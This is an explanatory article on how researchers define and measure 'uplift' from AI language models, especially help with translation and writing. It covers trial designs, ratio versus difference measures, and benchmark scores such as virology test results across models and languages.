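# Language uplift: how far AI language models lower barriers for people, and how this is measured

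## What uplift means and which barriers language models can lower

In AI evaluation, uplift is the change in what a person achieves on a task because they have access to an AI system. It is measured against the same person, or a similar group of people, doing the task without the system. A student who finishes a lab report in two hours with a chatbot, but would have needed three without it, has gained an hour. If the student would have finished in two hours anyway, the uplift is zero. Uplift can also be negative, when the tool wastes the user's time or misleads them.

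Researchers who study the dangers of AI use "uplift" mostly for help with harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or planning a biological attack. The term also applies to harmless tasks like office work and study. Most of the AI systems involved are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to a request. A model can translate a manual, supply a fact that the manual leaves out, or write and run the code that the manual describes. *Language uplift* is the part of this help that comes from the model's command of language, such as translation.

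A *human uplift study* measures uplift with real participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, describes it as a study in which people attempt difficult tasks, such as completing a biological protocol, with and without AI assistance. NAAIMES (2026), in a best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, calls the condition without AI the "status quo".

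### The comparison in symbols

Statisticians express this kind of comparison with *potential outcomes*, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, place human uplift studies in the same framework. For a person *i*, write Yᵢ(1) for the result that person would get with the AI system and Yᵢ(0) for the result without it. The uplift for that person is

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

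Nobody can observe both terms. Someone who has already solved a problem with a model's help cannot go back and solve it for the first time alone. So researchers give up on the individual and estimate the average over a population:

average uplift = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average. If a coin toss decides who gets the AI system, the people who get it are, apart from chance, no different from the people who do not. The first group's average result then estimates E[Y(1)], the second group's estimates E[Y(0)], and subtracting one from the other gives the average uplift. (This is the whole reason for randomizing.) The argument needs "with AI" and "without AI" to mean one definite thing each, and Paskov and colleagues point out that language models strain both conditions, since models change during a study and AI tools have spread through everyday work.

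Before a trial begins, researchers have to decide whether Y(1), the outcome under treatment, refers to being offered a model or to using it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly et al., 2026) separates the effect of offering people access from the effect among those who use it. The two can differ because some participants ignore the tool. A ministry that wants to know what happens when it buys chatbot licences for its staff needs the first effect, which also counts staff who never use their licences. An analyst worried about a determined attacker cares more about the second.

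Y(0), the outcome without AI, must be defined with the same care. A person without AI still has libraries, colleagues and a search engine. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) insist that the unassisted group keep its usual tools, because removing them would lower the baseline and exaggerate the uplift. The baseline is harder to choose once AI tools are themselves usual. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing models as the baseline for new ones. Small increases can compound. If each of five successive models raises the chance of a harmful success by a fifth over its predecessor, no single increase looks dramatic, but the last model gives about two and a half times the original chance. But a study of what one new release adds to the present world has to include earlier models in its baseline.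 Because the two baselines measure different things, an uplift figure means little unless readers know which one the study used.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses a stricter formal definition of uplift than an average gain. Under this definition, a person and an algorithm working together achieve uplift only if *every* type of person does better in expectation than alone. Suppose an AI system raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points and lowers experts' by 5, in a population split evenly between them. The average uplift is 7.5 points, but there is no uplift under the stricter definition. That definition suits a designer who wants to leave no group worse off, but it is a poor fit for risk assessment because a tool that helps one kind of attacker is dangerous even if it hinders the rest.

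### Ratio against difference

The formula above subtracts. Much of the AI literature divides instead, and the choice can change how alarming a result looks. Take two tasks on which an AI system raises the success rate:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 15 percentage points | 150 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 percentage points | 15 |

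The ratio is the same in both rows, but the difference is ten times as large in the first. To estimate how many more people will pass an exam, or how many more attacks will succeed, an analyst has to multiply the difference by the number of people who try. The ratio is more useful when the baseline in a trial is a poor guide to the baseline in the world. A trial of a dangerous skill, for example, has to use a safe and usually easier substitute task, so its success rates do not apply to the real task. An analyst may still assume that AI multiplies the chance of success by a similar factor in both tasks, and apply the ratio from the trial to a separate estimate of the real baseline, but the trial cannot test that assumption.

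Vaccaro and colleagues argue for measuring uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. A value of 1 means no change. They argue that because a ratio has no units, readers can compare studies that measure accuracy, speed or quality. If people cannot do a task at all without AI, H is zero and U becomes infinite. They treat an infinite value as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the system has turned someone incapable into a possible threat, and say it calls for the closest scrutiny.

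Going from impossible to possible does seem different in kind from going a bit faster, but a small sample can easily show no successes by chance, even when the task is possible. If nobody out of 20 succeeds without AI and one person out of 20 succeeds with it, the ratio of the two success rates is infinite, but the difference is 5 percentage points and could easily be due to luck. The baseline also limits how large the ratio can be. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers, but a success rate that starts above 20% cannot rise fivefold. Ratios also aren't always comparable across measures. A rise from 2 to 4 on a quality scale from 1 to 5 doubles the score, while the same improvement on a scale from 0 to 4 is a rise from 1 to 3, which triples it.

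Studies report uplift either as a difference or as a ratio. The "uplift model" in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) subtracts the existing risk from the risk after a developer deploys an AI assistant with safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the average risk with AI by the average baseline risk and calls the result "multiplicative uplift". In biology, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates earlier studies (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Several of their headline results are ratios, including a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices. That ratio could mean a rise from 5% to about 21%, or from 20% to about 83%. Studies should report both success rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

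Neither measure shows whether the person contributed anything, so Vaccaro and colleagues add a *synergy ratio*. It divides the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or the AI system alone, whichever is better. If people succeed 10% of the time alone and 25% with AI, while the system succeeds 40% of the time alone, uplift is 2.5 and synergy is about 0.6. People in this example do better with AI than without it, but worse than the system does alone.

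### The word and its users

Marketers used the word *uplift* before it was applied to language models. Suppose a bank mails an offer to a million customers, withholds it from another million chosen at random, and sees 10% of the first group and 6% of the second take up the product. The uplift of the mailing is 4 percentage points, so the mailing accounts for 40,000 of the 100,000 sales in the first group. *Uplift modelling* predicts which customers a mailing will sway; Radcliffe and Surry published an early account in 1999. The related data-mining term *lift* is a ratio rather than a difference, and the confusion between the two predates language models.

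Marketers also sort customers into four groups. Persuadables buy only if they get the mailing, sure things buy either way, lost causes never buy, and sleeping dogs buy only if they don't get the mailing. The same groups apply to AI if "buys" is replaced with "succeeds at the task" and "the mailing" with "AI access". Average uplift is then the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs. A measured uplift of 15 points could mean 15% persuadables and no sleeping dogs, or 25% persuadables and 10% sleeping dogs. This difference matters when assessing misuse, because in the second case AI has enabled 25 people in every hundred who could not have succeeded alone, rather than 15.

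None of this shows that AI researchers took the word from marketing. Kelly and colleagues call the marketing sense unrelated to the AI one, and any controlled comparison uses the same arithmetic. The word was in use in AI risk assessment by early 2024, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested whether its GPT-4 model helped people plan a biological attack. The newsletter essay *Uplift* quotes the company's finding of "at most a mild uplift". In 2026, Paskov and colleagues described "human uplift study" as a consensus label in AI policy.

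Kelly and colleagues compared how leading organizations use the term "uplift" and found definitions that contradict one another. The broadest is in *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), a guide to testing general-purpose AI from the American research institute RAND. By Kelly and colleagues' account, it defines uplift as any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, focuses more narrowly on how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in real life, compared with existing tools such as internet search. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and, in Kelly and colleagues' reading, gives no methodological definition. They write that OpenAI rarely uses the word, and then only for performance gains from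 one version of a model to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

That last description needs a qualification, because OpenAI's 2024 finding of "mild uplift" was about people. Organizations also switch between senses. RAND, which defines uplift broadly, later used the narrow sense in a trial for the British institute, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which gave AI tools to half of 157 participants to see how much lower-skilled attackers would gain. Organizations seem more likely to choose the sense that suits the task than to follow a fixed definition. The ambiguity matters when the word is used in a commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety threshold that depends on "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, but the word "material" doesn't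 specify how much uplift is needed.

Another objection to the term "uplift" is that it implies improvement. Kelly and colleagues argue that this biases how researchers design, analyse and report their studies, and they prefer the neutral term *treatment effect*. Paskov and colleagues keep "uplift" but call it a misnomer, citing a trial of software developers by Becker and colleagues in which access to AI did not increase performance. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't undermine the quantity being measured, which can be positive, negative or zero. Kelly and colleagues also propose a clumsy but very useful replacement: the effect of a named AI system on a named outcome for a named population, compared with a named alternative. Other studies can't check a claim about uplift unless it specifies all four.

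### The barriers in the way

Which outcome to name depends on what stands between a person and a goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) asks that the notion of uplift follow from an explicit risk model, meaning a stated account of how someone would get from intention to harm. The same discipline helps with harmless goals. Four of the obstacles on such a path are matters of language:

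- Foreign languages. A chemist in São Paulo may know her subject thoroughly and still write slow, awkward English, or be unable to read a useful paper in German. A swindler who wants victims in a country whose language he barely speaks has the same trouble.
- Professional register. Fluent speakers often do not know how a court filing, a grant application or a notice from a bank's fraud department is supposed to sound. A model can produce the right tone on request, for the honest applicant and for the impostor.
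- Specialist text. A tax ruling or a laboratory protocol may be in the reader's own language and remain opaque. A model can restate it more simply and then answer questions about the restatement, which a textbook cannot.
- The commands that software accepts. Databases, spreadsheets and programming tools demand exact syntax. A person who can describe the wanted result in ordinary words can leave the syntax to the model.

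Lowering one of these barriers helps only the people it was holding back. Translation doesn't help a chemist who grew up speaking English, for example. The same model can therefore provide a large uplift to one population and none to another on the same task. This is one reason the AI Safety Institute tests "representative users", such as novices or computer science undergraduates.

Other barriers have little to do with language. Laboratory work requires equipment and materials, which cost money, and someone motivated to get the result. It also requires manual skill, much of it tacit, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A model can explain how to handle a pipette, but the user still has to practise. Models may become somewhat more helpful with such skills: *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that vision, video and voice will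 matter for an AI lab assistant to low-skilled users.

These barriers limit what help with language can achieve. Suppose a project has two stages, understanding the instructions and carrying them out by hand. A novice has a 20% chance of completing the first stage and, after that, a 5% chance of completing the second, so the chance of completing both is 1%. If a model raises the first figure to 80%, the overall chance rises to 4%. Success becomes four times as likely for both the first stage and the whole project, but the gain is 60 percentage points for the first stage and only 3 for the project. Even perfect understanding of the instructions would raise the overall chance only to 5%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes biological risk similarly. It finds large gains at the informational stage and low, uncertain ones for the whole chain, with physical work and tacit knowledge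 as the tightest constraints at present. A study that tests only the written plan would therefore measure the large gain but not how much the later stages limit it.

A model can change how many people act on their motives without changing the motives themselves. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* treats causing harm as a task that takes time, and considers how many novices would be willing to spend that time. If a task takes 300 hours, perhaps only a few fanatics will attempt it. If a model cuts that to 100 hours, partly by sparing people the work of reading and drafting in a foreign language, some less committed people may attempt it too. A trial that gives every participant the same task and pays them to attempt it will not measure this effect.

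Language uplift here means the share of total uplift that a model produces by lowering the four language barriers. The term has no settled technical definition, and its boundaries are unclear. A model that explains a protocol and adds a step the text omitted is helping with language but also supplying knowledge. When a model turns a plain request into a working script, understanding the request is language help, while designing and running the program is partly automation. A single reply often contains all of these, and a participant's score at the end of a trial measures only their combined effect.

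## How to separate help with language from other help

Most human uplift studies compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't, so they measure the combined effect of the chatbot's fluency, knowledge, planning and feedback. They can't show how much of that effect would remain if the chatbot had the same knowledge but wrote badly.

People also get these kinds of help together in ordinary use. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) describes small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria that use AI tools to produce first drafts for clients and to get the tone and English right. One participant valued the "very, very good English", and a financial services consultant said the tool made the work faster. If such a business wins more clients, we can't tell from its sales figures whether the reason was better English or faster work.

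Researchers can look for evidence of each kind of help within the same trial. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI system. It examines separately how the agents handled common and rare problems, and how their written English changed. This can show that the agents received both kinds of help, but not how much each contributed to the gain in productivity, because the same suggestions provided both.

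*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency. A grader who reads a polished laboratory plan may credit its author with knowledge the author lacks, and so mistake help with language for help with biology.

Three study designs come closer to separating help with language from other help. Researchers can compare first-language and second-language users, each with and without AI. They can add a group whose tool only translates and edits. Or they can keep the content of a text fixed and vary only how well it is written.

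### Comparing first- and second-language users

A second-language user should get the same help from a chatbot as a first-language user, plus help with the foreign language. Subtracting one group's gain from the other's should leave the extra help. Let F(1) and F(0) be the average results of first-language users with and without AI, and S(1) and S(0) the same averages for second-language users:

extra gain = [S(1) − S(0)] − [F(1) − F(0)]

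With invented success rates:

| Group (invented numbers) | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language users | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Second-language users | 40% | 65% | 25 points |

The extra gain is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 5.

Those 15 points leave out part of language uplift. First-language users also get help with professional register, specialist text and software commands. That help is part of their 10 points, so the subtraction removes it. At best, the extra gain measures only help with the foreign language.

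A difference in gains between first-language groups may not be due to language. Randomly assigning AI access within each group lets researchers measure the causal effect of access on that group, but they can't randomly assign a first language. The difference could come from other differences between the groups, such as training in the subject or practice with chatbots. Paskov and colleagues warn that uneven AI literacy can confound results, and the experts they interviewed suggest training participants beforehand or randomizing separately within levels of experience.

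The groups may also use the tool differently. *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of college writing classes in which non-native English speakers put less AI-generated text into their papers than their classmates did. If the same happened in a trial, the second-language group would use the tool less, and its extra gain would understate how much the tool helps people who use it fully.

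Ceiling effects can make other kinds of help look like help with language. Suppose an AI system gives no help with language but enables half of the people who would otherwise have failed a task to succeed. A group that starts at a 90% success rate rises to 95%, while a group that starts at 50% rises to 75%. The weaker group gains 20 percentage points more, although the system helped the same share of would-be failures in both groups.

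The invented table has this problem too. AI cuts failures among first-language users by a quarter, from 40% to 30%. The same proportional cut would lower second-language users' failures from 60% to 45%, a gain of 15 points, but they gained 25. The extra gain is therefore 15 points if general help adds the same number of points to each group, and 10 if it removes the same share of failures. We can't tell from the four success rates which assumption is right. Using a harder task would help, as would comparing second-language users with first-language users who do equally badly without AI.

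That last comparison matters because weak writing skills are easy to confuse with difficulty writing in a foreign language. The American public broadcaster KQED reported on a university where the writing of "linguistically disadvantaged" students improved most after ChatGPT appeared. But students who arrived with weak writing skills also improved unusually fast. Stronger writers may have used the tool less, or had less room to improve.

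Measuring the extra gain by subtraction also takes many participants. With two groups of equal size, the standard error (a measure of how far chance could move an estimate) is about twice as large for the extra gain as for the average gain in the same trial, so equal precision takes about four times as many people. A project at Carnegie Mellon University made the full comparison, with first- and second-language students each preparing memos with and without generative AI. Its statistics imply that only about two dozen students took part, too few to detect anything but a large difference between the groups.

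Even a very large trial can fail to detect whether a writing tool helps non-native speakers more than native speakers. In 2021, before ChatGPT, an online labour market randomly offered a tool that corrects spelling, grammar and style to half of 480,948 new jobseekers. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) compared its effect on people who logged in from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia with its effect on everyone else. Country of login is a crude stand-in for first language. For the chance of being hired, the standard error was 0.08 percentage points for the average effect and 0.21 for the difference between the groups, partly because only 18% of the jobseekers analysed logged in from those four countries. The trial could easily have missed a difference as large as the average effect.

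Some studies come close to this design but leave out one condition. In *AI-Based Speaking Assistant* (2025), 31 teams, each with two native English speakers and one non-native speaker, did two group tasks. The non-native speaker had an AI assistant for one of them, and the native speakers never had it. A quiet native speaker might have gained just as much from the assistant, so the study can't show whether any benefit came from help with language in particular.

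Other studies have the same people work in both languages, which removes the differences between groups. In two of the four treatments in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), bilingual participants wrote one charity advertisement in English and one in Spanish, both with a language model's help and in varying order. Adding the same two tasks without AI would show how much the model helps in each language. The participants' subject knowledge and experience with chatbots would be constant, but the model may be better in English than in Spanish.

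Researchers who study publications make a similar subtraction without random assignment. For example, *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) uses a control group of articles whose authors work at American and British institutions and are classed by the researchers as ethnically English.

### Adding a tool that only handles language

A trial with three arms avoids comparing different kinds of people. One arm gets no tool, one gets a tool that only translates and edits, and one gets a full chatbot. If N, L and C stand for the three arms, the total gain splits into two steps:

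E[Y(C)] − E[Y(N)] = {E[Y(L)] − E[Y(N)]} + {E[Y(C)] − E[Y(L)]}

In the table, second-language users succeed 40% of the time with no tool and 65% of the time with a chatbot. If they succeed 52% of the time with the language tool (also an invented number), then 12 points of the 25-point gain come from the language tool and 13 from everything the chatbot adds to it.

The equation always balances, because the result for the language tool appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. It doesn't follow that language is worth 12 points in every situation. Suppose a fourth arm receives the chatbot's facts and plans but no help with language, and 45% succeed:

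| Invented success rates | No help with language | Help with language |
|---|---|---|
| No help with knowledge | 40% | 52% |
| Help with knowledge | 45% | 65% |

Help with language adds 12 points for people who lack the extra knowledge and 20 points for people who have it. The separate effects of language and knowledge sum to 12 + 5 = 17 points, but together they add 25, so 8 points come from the combination. This is plausible, since someone who can't follow a protocol has little use for an additional fact about it. The combined gain can also be smaller than the sum, when the same people would succeed with either kind of help alone. Researchers could average over the two orders in which the help can be added, which assigns 16 points to language and 9 to knowledge, but this average is a convention, and it hides that the value of language help depends on what else a person has.

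A fourth arm would be hard to build, because a model can't easily pass on knowledge without also explaining it. The language-only arm has a milder version of this problem, since a translation tool that picks the correct technical term also supplies a little knowledge of chemistry. A tool limited to translating and editing also can't explain specialist text or turn a plain request into a software command, although both belong to language uplift. The 12 points would then understate the effect of language help, and the 13 points would include some of it. Both tools should run on the same underlying model, or the second step may partly reflect better prose rather than more knowledge.

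Existing studies cover parts of this design. Van Inwegen and colleagues had an arm without a tool and an arm with a language tool, but no arm with a chatbot. In *ChatLearn* (2026), Chinese speakers chatted in writing with native English speakers. The control group had help with understanding and expression, and the other group also had features for learning English. The study therefore has no arm without a tool, and the features it adds are still help with language.

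Xiao, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, paired 45 recent Chinese immigrants to the United States with local residents for a written conversation about choosing housing. All the immigrants wrote in Mandarin and had machine translation into English. Some could only label the quality of the translation, some could edit it, and some could edit it with hints from a language model. Comparing the two editing groups isolates what the hints add to ordinary translation, but the study has no group without translation to compare against.

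Statistically, a trial can have more than two arms. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues point out in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that their framework for comparing decisions with and without AI extends to more conditions, including one in which the AI system decides alone. The obstacle is the cost of the additional participants each extra arm needs.

A larger trial could run all three arms in both language groups. If the 15 extra points in the earlier example come from language, most of them should appear with the language tool alone. If they appear only with the full chatbot, the groups probably differ in something else, such as subject knowledge or how they use the chatbot.

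### Keeping the content fixed

Researchers can also leave AI users out of the experiment and vary the text itself. They prepare two versions with the same content, one well written and one badly written, and show each reader only one. If readers respond differently, the quality of the language caused the difference. Researchers could study phishing the same way, using two versions of one fraudulent message.

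*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) used this design on 30 economics papers by PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom were not native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours in all on each paper. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, never both versions of the same paper, and the researchers didn't tell them that any had been edited. Eighteen writing experts separately rated the prose to check whether the editing had changed it as intended.

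The editing may have changed the papers' content as well as their language. One editor rearranged parts of the introduction before the other polished the sentences, and the guidelines required the abstract to state the question, the method and the main findings. The students checked that the meaning had not changed, but an abstract that now states its main finding gives the reader more information as well as better English. The economists spent a median of only four and a half minutes on each paper, and prose may matter more in a quick reading than in a full review.

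Feld and colleagues cite earlier experiments that manipulated legal documents and financial reports, and a 1980 experiment in which Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers. Armstrong's results suggested that experts rated the better-written versions less favourably, so studies need to test whether better writing raises or lowers ratings.

The same method works on requests people send to a model. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real chatbot requests written in Chinese and had a model translate each into English at various levels of proficiency. They set the level separately for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling, and produced 190,911 versions. Human raters gave a sample of 100 translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning.

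Language is hard to isolate. The scale for *content* covers relevance and how deeply the writer develops an idea, so a request that scores low on it may ask for something vaguer. Varying only grammar and spelling would be a cleaner test, but it would miss much of what makes writing fluent. Any study of this kind has to decide what counts as language and what counts as content, and the size of the language effect depends on that decision.

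Even a perfect version of the design measures only how much difference better language makes to a reader or a model. To measure uplift, researchers also need to know how much an AI system improves the user's language. The design also misses help with reading, because that help produces no edited text to judge.

### Older tools as the baseline

Second-language writers had machine translation and grammar checkers before chatbots, so an unassisted group should keep these among its usual tools. Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers state which technology or way of working an AI system displaces. One expert they interviewed gives the example of GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which arrived when programmers already had code-completion software.

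The choice of baseline affects the language part of the gain more than the rest, because the older tools helped with language and did little planning or explaining. Suppose 48% of the second-language users in the running example succeed with an older translator and a grammar checker:

| Tool (invented numbers) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Older translator and grammar checker | 48% |
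| Language model limited to translating and editing | 52% |
| Full chatbot | 65% |

Compared with no tool, the chatbot adds 25 points, 12 of them (about half) from language. Compared with the older tools, it adds 17 points, only 4 of them (less than a quarter) from language. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the help a chatbot provides, and the second measures what changed when chatbots replaced the older software.

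The smaller figures, which measure the gain over older tools, show how much language models have added to the abilities of students or scammers, provided that these people knew of the older tools and used them. For languages that older software translated badly, the baseline with older tools will be closer to the baseline with no tools.

Studies use different baselines, and a control group's label doesn't always show what help its members had. Van Inwegen and colleagues describe their control group as having no assistance, but jobseekers could paste in text they had written elsewhere, perhaps with a grammar checker. In *Exploring the effectiveness of ChatGPT-based feedback compared with teacher feedback and self-feedback* (2023), the instructions prohibited machine translation while students revised their Chinese-to-English translations. That rule makes sense for comparing kinds of feedback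 on a student's own work, but few translators outside a classroom would work under it.

*The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) compares compositions by ninety secondary-school students of English in Hong Kong. About half had help from language models released before ChatGPT, which serve as the baseline, and the rest had help from more advanced models. The comparison can show what newer models add over older ones, but not what either adds over a dictionary or an online translator.

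## Tests of the model alone, and how scores differ between languages

Testing a model on its own is much quicker than running a trial with people. The tester gives the model a fixed set of questions, called a *benchmark*, or has it work as an *agent*, which can run code and use other software over many steps to finish a task. Both methods measure the model's performance rather than a person's, so anyone using the scores as evidence of uplift has to argue that the model's abilities would let users do things they couldn't do before.

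*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes sample wording of this argument for developers. The threat in the sample is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous biological agent. Specialized laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such groups, so a model that gave accessible, PhD-level advice on them would be concerning. Expert consultants often describe troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed) as a necessary step, so the developer tests the model on troubleshooting questions.

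The argument is sensible, but it depends on, among other things, the user asking the right question. Specialists write the benchmark questions and know which details of the experiment matter, while a novice whose cells have died may not think to mention the temperature of the incubator.

The user must also recognise a good answer. Results from ABC-Bench, a set of agent tasks in biology, show how much this can matter. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one task in which the company's Beam model designed DNA fragments for ten target sequences and a program checked the designs. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts (82%), and it solved every target at least once in three tries. A user with such a program could find a good design for each of the ten targets, while a user who can't tell good designs from bad would get a good one only about 82% of the time. On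 another design task in the set, Beam's average score was 27.9%, while the best of its three attempts averaged 51.6%.

Finally, the user has to be able to act on the answer. An agent makes this easier by doing the computer work itself, but somebody still has to obtain the DNA and assemble it in a laboratory.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Models from several developers have been tested on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes it among the evaluations for one of the company's chemical and biological risk thresholds. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, describes it as 322 questions on practical virology, some with images, that focus on troubleshooting. The test concentrates on methods that are used in ordinary research but could also be misused, and it leaves out general molecular biology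 and overtly hazardous material.

Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Guessing rarely works, since there are 64 ways to mark six statements true or false. The strict scoring also makes differences between scores larger than the differences in accuracy on single statements. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, which is not quite true, a score of 52% would correspond to judging about 90% of single statements correctly, and a score of 21% to about 77%. The first score is about two and a half times the second, but a user who asks about one thing at a time would see only the difference between 90% and 77%.

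The experts used for comparison answered in the same format. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. According to the same paper, Götting and colleagues found in 2025 that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. Because the experts had the internet, the result also shows that specialists can't reliably look up these answers in half an hour. It doesn't show that the model does a virologist's job better than 94% of virologists, since most of that job isn't answering prepared questions.

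Scores have risen since. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54%, in a footnote, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organizations in June. Because the best models now outperform all the experts, further improvement will show only in the raw score, which can still rise because these models miss nearly half the questions.

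Models that anyone can download are doing about as well. Reflection AI ran 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a second version of the test, from July 2026. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4% and Beam scored 52%, against 21.1% for experts. (The questions differ from those in the first version and leave out images, so 56.4% here doesn't beat 54% there.)

Reflection AI cautions that VCT scores do not directly measure how far a model improves a user's experimental performance. In a small study in the same report, twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, which score 52% and 50.5% on the VCT questions, yet seventeen of the twenty plans scored zero. The company concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the study can't support this because every participant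 had a model. The three who scored above zero might have scored zero without one. The zeros also don't prove that the models' knowledge was useless to novices, because writing a whole plan is a much longer task than answering a VCT question, and the models may have refused some requests.

### Elicitation

A score also depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Small formatting mistakes can change the result. Reflection AI noticed that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which made the scoring program treat clear answers as missing, so the company removed the sign before scoring. Testers also decide how long a model may reason, how many attempts count and which tools it gets. The 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is its score without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent.

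Refusals cause a harder problem. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of a related test on human pathogens. Counting refusals as wrong answers could understate the model's knowledge. Leaving them out bases the score on less than a tenth of the questions, and those are probably not representative of the whole test.

Users may be worse than testers at eliciting answers from a model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often outscored the novices using them. But people can also question several models for hours and refine their plans as they go, while most benchmarks record one reply to one prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore think a single-reply score could overestimate or underestimate uplift.

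### Scores by language

Tests of dangerous capabilities exist mainly in English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. For other languages, the evidence comes mostly from tests of general knowledge, medicine and translation. Researchers call a language *high-resource* if it has plenty of digital text for training models, and *low-resource* if it has little.

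On tests of general knowledge, the strongest models now score almost as well in other languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives results on Global-MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's own English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% in Yoruba, the lowest of the languages listed, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% in Yoruba. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using the highest effort setting, which many users won't choose.

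Expressing a score as a percentage of the English score makes the gap look smaller than it may feel to a user. If Haiku scored 90% in English (an invented number), a score 87.0% as high would be about 78%, and the share of wrong answers would rise from 10% to about 22%.

A model that reads a language well can pick the right answers in a multiple-choice exam, but users also need it to write the language. Tests closer to writing show wider gaps between languages. *M-GATE* (2026) scores translation. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has models translate texts through sequences of languages and back, and another model judges how much of the original is preserved. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tests linguistic ability directly in open models, using a format in which guessing scores 50%.

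| Test | Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, relative to English | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% (Spanish) | 98.5% (Yoruba) |
| Exam questions, relative to English | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% (Spanish) | 87.0% (Yoruba) |
| Round-trip translation, out of 100 | Gemini-3-Flash | 93.0 | 79.4 |
| Translation, out of 1 | Average of recent models | 0.85 | 0.51 |
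| Linguistic ability | Gemma 4 (31B), base version | 98.9% | 60–69% (range for all models) |

The rows use different scales and sets of languages, so comparisons are mainly useful within a row. In the last row, the models' scores in the low-resource languages are only 20 to 38% of the way from what guessing would achieve to a perfect score. Translation is improving quickly, though. The low-resource average in *M-GATE* rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive releases, and the best recent models reach about 0.74.

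Accuracy can depend more on the model than on the language. *HealMed* (2026) compares 14 models on medical questions. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84%, while no open or specialized medical model got above 60%. The best of the open and specialized models, Qwen3-32B-thinking, was 21.7 percentage points less accurate in these languages than in six higher-resource ones. A Zulu-speaking nurse may therefore get much better help from a subscription to a leading model than from a free model running on the clinic's own computer.

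People who also know English can avoid much of the gap between languages by asking in English. Those who don't know English have the most to gain from language help, but they have to ask questions and read replies in the model's weakest languages. Translation into a language the user can't read is harder still, because the user can't recognise a bad result. This limits fraudsters and legitimate businesses equally when they write to people abroad.

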